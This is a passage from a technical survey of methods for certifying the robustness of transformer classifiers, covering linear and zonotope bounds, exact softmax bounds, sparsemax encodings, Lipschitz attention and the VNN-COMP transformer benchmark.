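| Yelp | 2 | 91.5 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 91.6 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 83.2 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 83.5 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 83.9 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

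With interval bounds, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of between 300 and 1,400 with each added layer, so these bounds are useless here. With linear bounds, it shrinks by a factor of 6.7 on Yelp and 2.6 on SST between one and three layers. Perturbing two words at once roughly halves the radius, to 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST with three layers.

The distance to the nearest label-changing word hardly changes with depth, which suggests that the verifier gets worse in deeper networks, not the networks themselves. This isn't conclusive, because that distance is only an upper bound on the true robust radius, and a closer vector that corresponds to no word might also change the label. A gradient attack on the embeddings would have given a tighter bound.

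Even loose radii can help identify which words matter to the network. Shi and colleagues used them to rank words in 100 SST sentences by importance, assuming that an important word should have a small certified radius. They scored each word by how far human raters had placed it from neutral. The words ranked most important by radius scored 0.57 on average, compared with 0.47 for those ranked most important by gradients. The words ranked least important scored 0.01 on average with radii and 0.40 with gradients.

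### The altered layer normalization

The transformers in the table are nonstandard because Shi and colleagues removed the division by σ from layer normalization and kept only the subtraction of the mean.

They did so because σ is the square root of an average of squares. If an entry's distance from the mean can be positive or negative, the best linear lower bound on its square is 0. With many such entries, the lower bound on σ comes close to zero, and the upper bound on 1/σ becomes enormous. With standard layer normalization, the one-layer Yelp network had a certified radius of 0.019, while the nearest label-changing word was 15.4 away. The certified radius was thus about 0.1% of that distance, compared with 48% for the altered network. (The raw radii aren't comparable, because standard normalization makes the network insensitive to the scale of the embeddings.)

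The change reduced clean accuracy on Yelp by 0.2 points with one layer and 0.5 with two, and slightly raised it on SST. But a certificate for the altered network does not apply to the standard one, and most published language models use some normalization that divides by an input-dependent scale. Shi and colleagues did not attempt large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

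### Blending the planes

Two groups have since improved the planes, and both arrived at the same family of bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from the two upper planes, U₁ and U₂. The lower of the two at each point is the tighter bound, but it has a fold, so it is no longer linear. They write it as

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

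and then replace the ReLU by its lower line with slope α, as CROWN does for ordinary neurons. The result is (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, a blend of the two planes. Gradient ascent can tune α separately for every product. Shi and colleagues' choice is α = 0.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, derive the same blends from a different observation. The average gap of a blend is the blend of the average gaps, so every α is equally good on average. But a proof depends on the gap at the input where the correct label has the smallest margin. Tuning α shrinks the gap there and widens it at other inputs. In the x·x example, α = 0.5 raises the lower bound from −3 to −1.

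Huang and colleagues tried one to three layers, both datasets and three norms. Tuned blends raised the average certified radius in all 18 settings, by between 0.3% and 10%. With three layers on Yelp, for example, the ℓ2 radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142. Their introduction describes this as verifying 85% of the instances that existing methods can't, but the experiment shows only that one of their two methods certified a larger radius in more than 85% of cases. Checking a single radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the baseline. (Their baseline is Shi and colleagues' method, yet its radius of 0.130 is almost twice the 0.072 in the table above. The networks and sentences differ, so radii from separate papers are hard to compare.)

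The gains from tuning seem to grow with depth. Liu and colleagues tested networks with up to six layers, and also TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT, perturbing one word within an ℓ1 ball. With one layer, the tuned blends did about as well as the original planes. With six, the tuned blends certified radii up to 3.6 times larger, so at least part of the loss in certified radius with depth comes from the verifier. Tuning also raised the average verification time on the six-layer SST network from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

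Liu and colleagues also propose a quick rule that picks one of the two planes for each product, depending on whether U₁ − U₂ can go further above or below zero. Their formula for this range uses only the separate bounds on x and y. Taken literally, it always gives a tie, because U₁ − U₂ then runs from −w to w, where w is again the product of the widths. The rule still certified radii up to 1.8 times larger in their experiments. Their program may use more information than the formula, or the gain may come from how it breaks ties.

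### Zonotopes for transformers

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduces a verifier called DeepT. The symbols of an ordinary zonotope range over [−1, 1] independently, so they describe a box, which fits an ℓ∞ ball exactly but an ℓ2 ball badly. In 256 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

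DeepT's multi-norm zonotope adds a second group of symbols, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, whose joint ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm is at most 1. Each neuron is then a constant plus a weighted sum of both kinds of symbol. If a neuron equals 0.1 times the sum of 256 of the new symbols, its range is ±1.6 under the ℓ2 limit, compared with ±25.6 if the symbols were ordinary ones.

Sums and scalings of zonotopes are exact, as Bonaert and colleagues note, so every fixed weight matrix is easy. A product needs an approximation. If x = c₁ + u and y = c₂ + v, where u and v are weighted sums of symbols, then

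xy = c₁c₂ + c₁v + c₂u + uv.

The first three terms again form a zonotope, but uv does not. The verifier bounds uv by an interval, which it represents by a constant and a new symbol.

A crude way to bound uv is to multiply the largest possible sizes of u and v. For x·x with x = e₁, that gives [−1, 1], no better than intervals. A more careful method bounds the products of pairs of symbols. Since e₁² lies in [0, 1], x·x becomes 0.5 + 0.5e₂, and the bound is exact. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of symbols. DeepT's fast variant runs on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, while reproducing all the experiments takes 24 GB, according to the *DeepT* code repository.

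New symbols also accumulate. A 32-word sentence and four heads give 4,096 scores per layer, and each score can add a symbol even before the softmax adds its own. A verifier can reduce the number of symbols by keeping those with the largest coefficients and merging the rest into one new symbol per neuron. For example, if x = e₁ + 0.1e₂ − 0.2e₃ and y = e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.2e₃, merging the last two symbols gives x = e₁ + 0.3e₄ and y = e₁ + 0.3e₅. Each neuron keeps its range of ±1.3, so the step is sound. But x − y now ranges over ±0.6 instead of ±0.4, because e₂ no longer cancels.

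On the same two datasets, Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous best, but Huang and colleagues say that DeepT is much faster than backward propagation and does not certify more. They may be comparing DeepT with different baselines. DeepT's repository lists CROWN-BaF, the mixed algorithm, as its baseline, and the fully backward version is slower and somewhat tighter. Neither of the 2026 papers on blended planes reports running DeepT, so it is unclear which approach now gives larger radii on deep networks.

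Zonotopes also lose precision with depth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that when a related kind of zonotope was carried through a small four-layer transformer one layer at a time, the bounds became useless in every multi-layer test. The paper instead proposes approximating all the earlier layers at once, using their derivative at the original input, and estimating the approximation error from 30 perturbed inputs. The sampled error can be smaller than the true error, so this method doesn't give a certificate in the sense used here.

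Exact methods avoid this looseness but work only on small or specially designed networks. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), for example, verified transformers that replace softmax with sparsemax.

### What a text certificate covers

Each radius above defines a ball around one word's embedding. The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same if any vector in the ball replaces that embedding while every other word stays fixed. Most of these vectors correspond to no word. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the ball may contain few meaningful words, and it may contain none except the original.

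If a synonym's embedding lies inside the ball, the certificate covers that substitution. But nothing guarantees that synonyms lie close together or that nearby words have similar meanings. A failed certificate is also hard to interpret, because the input that breaks the network may be a vector that no sentence can produce.

When only one word can change, a simpler and exact method is to run the network once for every word in the vocabulary, which is how Shi and colleagues found the last column of their table. This checks every possible substitution for that word, including those far outside any certified ball. An embedding certificate is more useful when several words can change at once, or when the input is continuous, such as sound or an image.

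A synonym perturbation set lists the allowed replacements for each word, which excludes vectors that correspond to no word. The attacker may replace any number of words, so if each of 20 words has four synonyms, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sentences to check. A verifier can instead enclose each word's options in a continuous set, such as the smallest box that contains their embeddings, and certify all combinations at once. Certification may then fail even when the model is robust to every allowed substitution, because the box also contains points other than the embeddings of the allowed words. For example, the smallest box that contains (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1).

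Bonaert and colleagues were the first to certify transformers against synonym attacks on long sequences. They report a high success rate on sequences where checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as certification.

A synonym certificate applies to real sentences, so it is easier to use than a radius, but its value depends on the list of synonyms. The certificate doesn't cover natural replacements that the list omits. If the list allows "cool" for "cold", the certificate also requires the same label for "a cool waiter" and "a cold waiter", which a good classifier should perhaps tell apart.

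Neither kind of set includes adding or deleting a word. Transformers mark each word's place with a position encoding, often a vector added to its embedding, so inserting one word near the start changes the input at every later position. A typing error can have the same effect if it splits a word into more tokens. According to *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024), earlier certifiers for transformers handled only specific edits that preserve the sentence's length. The paper's method, ARC-Tran, tracks the shifted position encodings, so it can also certify edits that change the length.

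## How tightly can the softmax function be bounded?

When a verifier reaches the softmax in an attention layer, it usually has a lower and an upper bound on each score. It then has to bound how much the weighted average of the values can change.

### Three bounds on one example

Suppose three positions have values 3, 1 and 0, and each score can range from −0.5 to 0.5. If the scores are equal, each weight is 1/3 and the output is about 1.33. The verifier needs the lowest output an attacker can reach.

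The crudest method bounds each weight separately. A weight is lowest when its own score is −0.5 and the other two are 0.5, which gives 1/(1 + 2e), or 0.155. The opposite case gives the highest weight, 0.576. Giving both positive values the lowest weight yields a lower bound on the output of 3 × 0.155 + 1 × 0.155 = 0.62.

For those weights to sum to one, the third would have to be 0.689, which is above its maximum. If the verifier also requires the weights to sum to one, the first, second and third weights in the worst case are 0.155, 0.269 and 0.576, and the output is 0.73. Bonaert and colleagues enforced this condition in their verifier, but Shi and colleagues did not.

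Even these weights cannot occur together, because the first weight falls to 0.155 only if the second score is 0.5, while the third rises to 0.576 only if the second score is −0.5. The output's true minimum is 0.85, reached when the third score is 0.5 and the other two are −0.5, so the attacker can lower the output by at most 0.49. Bounding each weight separately overstates this drop by almost half, and also requiring the weights to sum to 1 still overstates it by almost a quarter.

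### Curved bounds

These bounds are constants, but CROWN requires bounds that are linear functions of the scores, so that shared terms can cancel. The first transformer verifiers used separate lines to bound the exponentials and the reciprocal of their sum. In the example, this gives a lower bound of 0.34 on the output, well below the bound from the crudest method.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, put off the straight lines for as long as possible. One of their lower bounds on the first weight is

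p₁ ≥ e^{x₁} / (C₁(x₁) + … + C_K(x_K)),

where x₁ to x_K are the scores and C_j is the straight line joining the two ends of the exponential curve over the range of x_j. The line lies above the curve, so the denominator is too large and the fraction too small, which makes the bound valid. It is exact wherever every score is at an end of its range.

The bound is also convex (it curves upwards), so an optimiser can reliably find its lowest point, and any plane that touches it lies below it everywhere. A verifier can therefore use one such plane as its linear bound instead of composing a separate line for every operation. In the example, the curved bound gives 0.83, close to the true 0.85. The plane that touches it at the midpoint gives 0.70, which is looser than the 0.73 from plain numbers. But the plane still depends on the scores, so it can give a tighter result inside a network.

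The older upper bounds were even looser. If the difference between two scores can be anything from −2 to 2, the first weight never exceeds 0.88, so 0.88 is itself a constant upper bound. When the scores are equal, the weight is 0.5, but the older linear upper bound is 0.91, which is looser than the constant. Wei and colleagues derive their bound from the logarithm of the weight, which is a concave function of the scores, and get 0.67 at the same point. For small weights among 16 scores, they found that the older bound's average error was at least ten times that of the constant bound.

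They tested the touching planes on three MNIST classifiers, each with one attention layer. The table gives the share of the first 500 test images that were certified, first with the older linear bounds and then with the best of the new ones.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ε = 4/256 | ε = 5/256 | ε = 6/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.2 | 74.0 / 84.0 | 67.8 / 81.2 | 61.2 / 76.4 |
| Medium | 98.2 | 60.0 / 84.6 | 30.0 / 71.6 | 11.0 / 46.0 |
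| Large | 99 | 42.0 / 70.8 | 13.0 / 41.2 | 1.6 / 11.6 |

The variant that measures every score relative to the one with the highest midpoint was best in all nine cases. This approach works well when one weight dominates. Other bounds did better on some images, and running all four kinds certified 2,628 of the 4,500 cases, compared with 2,572 for this variant alone.

On SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, the gain was much smaller. The classifier was about 74% accurate. When every embedding coordinate could change by 0.16, the certified share rose from 26.4% to 28.2%, and at 0.04 or less there was no difference.

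These networks are transformers only in a loose sense. The SST-2 model joins the embeddings of 50 words into one long vector, compresses it to 16 numbers, and splits those into two "positions" of eight. Its softmax weighs these two groups of features rather than the 50 words. Even the large MNIST network has only four positions. The small MNIST network has the same attention block as the SST-2 model and gained 10 to 15 points, so the size of the block does not explain the weak result on text.

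Wei and colleagues also bounded the softmax at the end of a classifier. Certifying the predicted label doesn't require bounding this softmax, because it never changes which score is highest, but certifying the classifier's confidence does. They averaged the predictions of five small MNIST networks and bounded the log loss, which penalises low confidence in the right label. Without perturbation, the average loss was 0.105. At ε = 4/256, the older bounds guaranteed an average loss below 0.726, and the curved bounds guaranteed one below 0.690. An attack raised the loss to only 0.407. The curved bounds' small improvement increased the computing time per image from 11 to 92 seconds.

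### The exact minimum

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, showed that the exact minimum is easy to compute. Write y₁, y₂ and y₃ for the exponentials of the scores. The output in the example is then

(3y₁ + 1y₂ + 0y₃) / (y₁ + y₂ + y₃),

which is an average of 3, 1 and 0 in the proportions y₁, y₂ and y₃.

Raising one score while holding the others fixed pulls the average towards that position's value. The output rises if that value is above the average of the other positions and falls if it is below, however large the score already is. (The derivative of (cy + A)/(y + D) is (cD − A)/(y + D)², and its sign does not depend on y.) The attacker can therefore move each score in turn to one end of its range without raising the output, so the minimum must occur at a corner, or vertex, of the box of possible scores.

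With three scores there are only eight corners, but with 128 there are about 3 × 10³⁸. Sorting the values rules out almost all of them. Call the lowest possible output ρ. At the minimum, every position whose value is below ρ should have its highest score, because extra weight there pulls the average down. Every position whose value is above ρ should have its lowest score. The only unknown is where ρ falls in the sorted list of values, and for K positions there are K + 1 places to try. The example has four:

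- all scores low: 1.33
- only the position with value 0 high: 0.85
- the positions with values 0 and 1 high: 0.89
- all scores high: 1.33

A program can sort the values and then compute every candidate from running totals, so the work grows in proportion to K log K.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no method can give a tighter bound from the same information. If a verifier has only the values and the range of each score, its bound must hold for every combination of scores in those ranges. One such combination gives 0.85, so any higher bound would be wrong. A tighter bound requires more information about the scores or the values.

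In a real network the values are also uncertain. The verifier works backwards from the gap between two labels to compute a lower bound on what each position's value contributes to that gap. Because attention weights are never negative, the verifier can replace the values with these lower bounds and still get a valid lower bound on the gap. It then solves one small problem for each row of scores and adds up the results.

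### How much the exact softmax helps

Rezazadeh and Davoodi built this step into CROWN and tested it on small vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch like a word. The MNIST networks have one attention layer followed by a linear classifier. The other networks have a complete transformer block, with attention and a feed-forward network, and for these the verifier kept the higher of CROWN's bound and the new one.

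| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | ε | CROWN (%) | With exact softmax (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 patches | 99.2 | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 patches | 99.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 patches | 99.3 | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 patches | 87.5 | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider block | 70.8 | 0.01 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider block | 70.8 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
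| Fashion-MNIST, narrower block | 67.2 | 0.02 | 9.6 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 in grey | 34.6 | 0.005 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in grey | 34.6 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The MNIST rows give shares of the correctly classified images, and the other rows give certified accuracy over 100 test images for each of five trained networks. The exact softmax helps little when ε is small, because the score ranges are then narrow enough for a straight line to fit well.

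The largest gains are in distinguishing 0s from 1s, which is an easy task. With all ten digits, most images remain uncertified at ε = 0.02.

The networks are also tiny. The wider block has vectors of length 32, four heads and 64 hidden neurons, about 8,400 weights in total. The narrower one, with vectors of length 16 and two heads, has about 3,200.

On MNIST with a complete block, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone. Sorting the values and trying the candidates took about 0.0002 seconds. Most of the time went into computing the ranges this step needs.

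Rezazadeh and Davoodi also compared their method with stronger verifiers on blocks with only four positions. With vectors of length 32 and ε = 0.03, CROWN certified 2 of 24 cases, CROWN with tuned slopes (α-CROWN) certified 6, and the exact softmax certified 12. Branch and bound, with up to ten minutes per case, certified 7, was inconclusive on 15, and crashed or ran out of memory on 2. In a second setting, with shorter vectors and a larger ε, the counts in the same order were 3, 12, 15 and 12. Twenty-four cases is a small sample, but the difference in time is clear, since the exact softmax took 0.04 seconds per case and branch and bound took several minutes.

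α-CROWN did better on a larger block with several heads, where it certified 41.0% at ε = 0.03 and the exact softmax 33.7%. At ε = 0.05 the order reversed, with 6.7% and 16.3%. Both bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute the two and keep the higher.

On synthetic problems, the exact softmax also gave tighter bounds than Wei and colleagues' method for every length from 4 to 128 positions. At 128 positions, the average distance between the certified bound and the best attack fell from 0.68 to 0.54. The gap is still large even though the method solves the softmax step exactly, so most of the looseness must come from elsewhere.

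### What the score ranges leave out

Bounding each score separately loses information about how the scores move together. Suppose the three scores in the example always rise and fall by the same amount. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the output is 1.33 for every input. But the ranges are still [−0.5, 0.5], so the best bound they allow is still 0.85. Some correlation of this kind is normal, because scores in the same row are all computed from the same query.

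Scores and values are also linked, because both come from the same embedding. Suppose the second and third scores are fixed at 0, and the first position's value is 3 − s, where s is its score. As s goes from −0.5 to 0.5, the value falls from 3.5 to 2.5. The lowest output is 1.20, at s = −0.5. A verifier that bounds scores and values separately combines the lowest value, 2.5, with the lowest score, −0.5, which no input produces, and gets a lower bound of 0.97.

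Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured these losses on very small networks, where they could compare the bounds with a dense grid of inputs. With one row of attention, replacing Wei and colleagues' bound with the exact softmax raised the certified bound by 0.048 on average. A gap of 0.205 remained, of which 0.048 came from treating the scores as independent and 0.157 from bounding the values separately.

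With two rows, using the exact softmax tightened the bound by 0.168 and left a gap of 0.379. Treating the scores as independent accounted for 0.228 of this gap. The other 0.151 arose because the verifier finds the worst case for each row separately, even if no single input is the worst for both. When a ReLU layer was added after the attention, that layer alone produced a gap of 0.625. The softmax therefore loosened the bound, but in these tests it was never the largest source of looseness.

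### Tuning the products

A verifier can also narrow the score ranges before they reach the softmax. The blended planes of Liu and colleagues do this by tightening the bounds on the products inside attention, without changing the softmax relaxation. A verifier could combine them with a tighter softmax relaxation, because the two improvements apply to different steps.

Tuning the blends resembles training a network. Each step runs the whole verifier once, computes a lower bound on the gap between the labels, and adjusts every blend to raise that bound. The verifier can stop once the bound is above zero. In one Yelp example, the original planes could not prove robustness, but tuning succeeded after about 800 steps. In another, tuning started from random blends and reached a proof after about 100 steps, but took about 600 to give a better bound than the original planes.

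Liu and colleagues report that tuning certified a smaller radius than the original planes in only one of 1,400 problems on ten networks. However, finding the largest radius took between 33 and 97 times as long with tuning. On TinyBERT, the average time for SST sentences rose from 4 seconds to almost 5 minutes. Their quick rule, which picks one plane for each product without tuning, took at most 1.7 times as long as using the original planes, but it more often certified a smaller radius than the original planes did.

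### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound can recover some of the lost correlation. For a ReLU, one split at zero removes the approximation. Products and exponentials remain curved after any number of splits, but each split lets the linear bounds fit more closely.

For the product x·x with x in [−1, 1], even the best blend of planes gave a lower bound of −1. If the verifier splits the range at 0, the planes give the true minimum, 0, on each half.

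Splitting the input range also tightens the bound when scores move together. In the example where all three scores are equal, splitting the input range from −0.5 to 0.5 into ten pieces raises the bound from 0.85 to 1.28, close to the true 1.33. That example has only one input, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² cases. The verifier therefore has to choose a few splits that tighten the bound a lot.

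GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues published in 2025, is a branch-and-bound method for general nonlinear functions. It estimates the benefit of each possible split from linear bounds already computed, and looks up the split point in a precomputed table. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses GenBaB for functions other than ReLU. The problem remains hard, as branch and bound ran out of time in most cases in the ten-minute runs on four-position blocks. It could in principle have beaten the exact softmax there, because splitting recovers correlations that score ranges leave out.

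### The vision-transformer benchmark

VNN-COMP has had a transformer benchmark since 2023. Its proposers, the α,β-CROWN team, based it on their work on general nonlinear functions. It contains two vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters:

- The first has two layers and cuts the 32 × 32 image into four patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Its clean accuracy is 59.78%.
- The second has three layers and uses sixteen patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Its clean accuracy is 62.21%. Its training loss included a small term for interval bounds.

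Both models have three attention heads. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the team replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which avoids the input-dependent division that loosened Shi and colleagues' bounds.

There are 100 images for each network, with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds per image. The team left out images on which a strong attack succeeded (100 steps of PGD from 1,000 starting points) and images that a plain CROWN-like method could certify. The share of the remaining images that a tool solves is therefore not a certified accuracy, because the easiest and hardest cases have been removed.

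The selection also makes the benchmark a poor test of soundness. Few if any of the images have adversarial examples, so the benchmark would rarely expose a faulty tool that labeled every image robust. Ladner and colleagues refer readers to a separate soundness benchmark, whose designers planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks seldom find.

In 2026 the benchmark was in the main track, and eight of the thirteen tools entered it: α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV, n2v, ACT and SuperSimple. Across the track's 24 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, vibecheck 3,108 and PyRAT 2,679. These totals do not show how many of the 200 transformer instances each tool solved, and most of the other benchmarks contain no attention.

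SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits into cases. The benchmark excludes images that plain CROWN can certify, so the images SuperSimple certifies there show the benefit of tuned slopes, and any others that α,β-CROWN certifies show the benefit of its more elaborate methods.

### How large are the certified transformers?

The benchmark's networks are more than a thousand times smaller than ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer with about 86 million parameters. Liu and colleagues certified larger text models. Their six-layer networks have vectors of length 512 and about 9 million weights, excluding the word-embedding table. TinyBERT has about 14.5 million parameters, most of them in its word-embedding table, and the smaller version of BERT has 110 million. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 70,000 times as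 many as TinyBERT.

A network can be easier or harder to verify than its parameter count suggests. Verifiers can usually certify even a large network if the perturbation set is small enough, and the TinyBERT certificates cover changes to one word's embedding. The 2026 competition also included image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some built from vision transformers. Only five input numbers can vary in that benchmark, so a verifier can split the input directly, which it cannot do with thousands of pixels. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), which works towards a set representation for verifying large GPT models.

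Long inputs may be a greater obstacle than the number of weights. If every token attends to every other, each attention head in each layer computes 10 billion scores for a text of 100,000 tokens, compared with 1,024 for a 32-word sentence. A verifier using the methods above needs a range for each score.

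## Can a transformer be certified by changing its attention or by adding noise?

The verifiers described so far try to bound the outputs of an unmodified softmax transformer. A designer can instead replace the attention with something easier to analyse, or keep the network and certify a vote over its predictions on many altered copies of the input.

### Sparsemax

Like softmax, sparsemax turns a list of scores into weights that sum to one, but it is piecewise linear. It subtracts the same number τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with τ set so that the results sum to one. For scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.6, τ is −0.15 and the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Softmax would give 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.

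Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, encode sparsemax exactly for a mixed-integer solver:

1. A grid of binary variables sorts the scores. Each row and column of the grid contains a single 1, and further constraints put the sorted scores in descending order.
2. For each k, a binary variable records whether the k-th largest score gets a positive weight. It does if 1 plus k times that score exceeds the sum of the k largest scores.
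3. The sum of these variables is the number of positive weights. A quadratic constraint then sets τ to the sum of the scores that keep a weight, minus 1, divided by their number.
4. Each weight is max(score − τ, 0), which is a ReLU.

The products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values become quadratic constraints. The solver then searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Like Shi and colleagues, Liao and colleagues remove the division by the standard deviation σ from layer normalization.

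Their networks warn a driver that the car is about to leave its lane. The input covers one second in ten time steps, with 14 features such as speed and distance from the lane's centre. Each network has about 1,600 neurons, and the attacker can change only the last time step. Even so, the problem has about 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables. On five inputs at ε = 0.05, the plain encoding took 2,367 seconds on average, and some runs hit the one-hour limit. Tighter intervals for the sparsemax weights and a search that moves outwards from the original input in steps of 0.01 cut the average to 223 seconds.

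The sorting grid makes larger networks hard to certify. Each row of n scores needs n² binary variables, so a head with n rows needs n³. That is 1,000 variables for ten time steps and about 7.5 million for the 196 patches of a standard vision transformer.

Because the method is exact, it can compare the robustness of two networks without the verifier's looseness affecting the result. Liao and colleagues compared their transformer with a fully connected network of similar size, but did not test convolutional networks. The transformer withstood a larger perturbation on 26 of 60 inputs and a smaller one on 32, with two ties, which is about what chance would give. In a second test, they trained five networks of each kind and checked each on 20 inputs at ε = 0.01. The fully connected networks were robust in all 100 checks and the transformers in 69.

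The second result is more convincing, but the 31 failures could come from as few as two of the five transformers. The paper's cautious conclusion that transformers are not necessarily more robust is justified, but its suggestion that they tend to be less robust is based on one small task and on networks without softmax.

The one-layer sparsemax network classified 98.3% of inputs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the softmax version. The certificates apply only to the sparsemax network, so this method can't certify a softmax transformer that is already in use.

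### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz certificate takes only a single run of the network, but it requires a known Lipschitz constant, and standard attention has none.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) shows why, using tokens that are single numbers. Suppose there are three tokens, x₁, s and −s, and all trained weights equal 1. Position 1 scores each token by multiplying it by x₁. When x₁ = 0, all the scores are 0 and its output is the average of the tokens, which is 0. If s = 100 and x₁ rises to 0.1, the scores of s and −s become 10 and −10, so nearly all the weight goes to s and the output jumps to almost 100.

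The output's rate of change at x₁ = 0 is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With n tokens, the rate is 1/n plus the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded, but the known bounds on that constant grow with sequence length and input size, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). Layer normalization limits the size of the tokens, but its division by σ, like attention, has no global Lipschitz constant.

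Kim and colleagues propose L2 attention, which scores two positions by the negative squared distance between query and key. Queries and keys must share weights. A token is then at distance zero from itself, so distant tokens get exponentially less attention than the token itself. In the three-token example, the rate of change at x₁ = 0 stays below 1.65 for every s. However, *LipsFormer* (2023) notes that sharing weights makes the model perform worse. It proposes a Lipschitz attention based on cosine similarity, which doesn't need shared weights.

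The proven ℓ2 bound for L2 attention still grows with the number of positions n, roughly as √n·log n. For 196 image patches, one head with queries of length 64, and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound is about 24. The bounds of successive layers multiply, so twelve such layers would have a bound of about 3 × 10¹⁶.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much accuracy a language model loses when its bound is small. Their model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted web text with 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, at which any certified radius is practically zero. On one batch of text, however, the largest internal value of the model with this bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. It therefore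 operates far from the worst case that the bound allows, and the large bound doesn't mean that it is fragile.

A local bound can be much tighter because it applies only near one input. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives one that depends on the attention weights. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in a row, the row contributes a factor of at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This is 0.5 if two positions share all the weight equally, 0.02 if their weights are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.005 if 196 positions share the weight equally. Attention is therefore least sensitive when it is either very concentrated or very even.

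This bound was tighter than earlier ones on a large vision transformer. But a certificate needs a bound that holds throughout the perturbation set, and Yudin and colleagues evaluated theirs only at single inputs. They used it to train networks and measured accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy under the strongest attack at ε = 2/255 rose from 2.1% to 3.6%, so even a perfect verifier could not certify an accuracy above 3.6% at that ε.

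### Certified accuracy without attention

*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) presents a vision transformer without attention. The network shifts part of each position's data to neighbouring positions, which doesn't amplify changes. The table shows the paper's comparison at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Network | How positions exchange information | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) |
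|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | L2 attention | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 |
| LipShiFT | shifts | 73.6 / 65.2 | 44.5 / 35.8 | 36.2 / 28.1 |
| CHORD LiResNet | convolution | 87.0 / 78.1 | 62.1 / 50.1 | 48.4 / 37.0 |

CertViT, the only network in the table with attention, is about as accurate as LipShiFT on unaltered images but has far lower certified accuracy. Part of the difference may be due to the extra generated images used to train LipShiFT for the two CIFAR sets. Without them, LipShiFT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.2%, still almost twice CertViT's.

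LipShiFT's own figures need some caution because its certificates may not be sound. Its training uses dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons, and Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz bound by 1 minus the dropout rate when they certify. This is valid only if the deployed network scales its values down by the same factor. Most current software does the scaling during training and leaves the deployed network unscaled. If LipShiFT does the same, its true Lipschitz constant could be larger than the stated one.

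*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) also uses shifts instead of attention, and scales this approach to between one and two billion parameters. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, which means that they don't change a vector's length. The paper also proves that if the image wraps around at its edges, the only single-channel convolutions that preserve length are shifts, with or without a change of sign. On ImageNet, its networks improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

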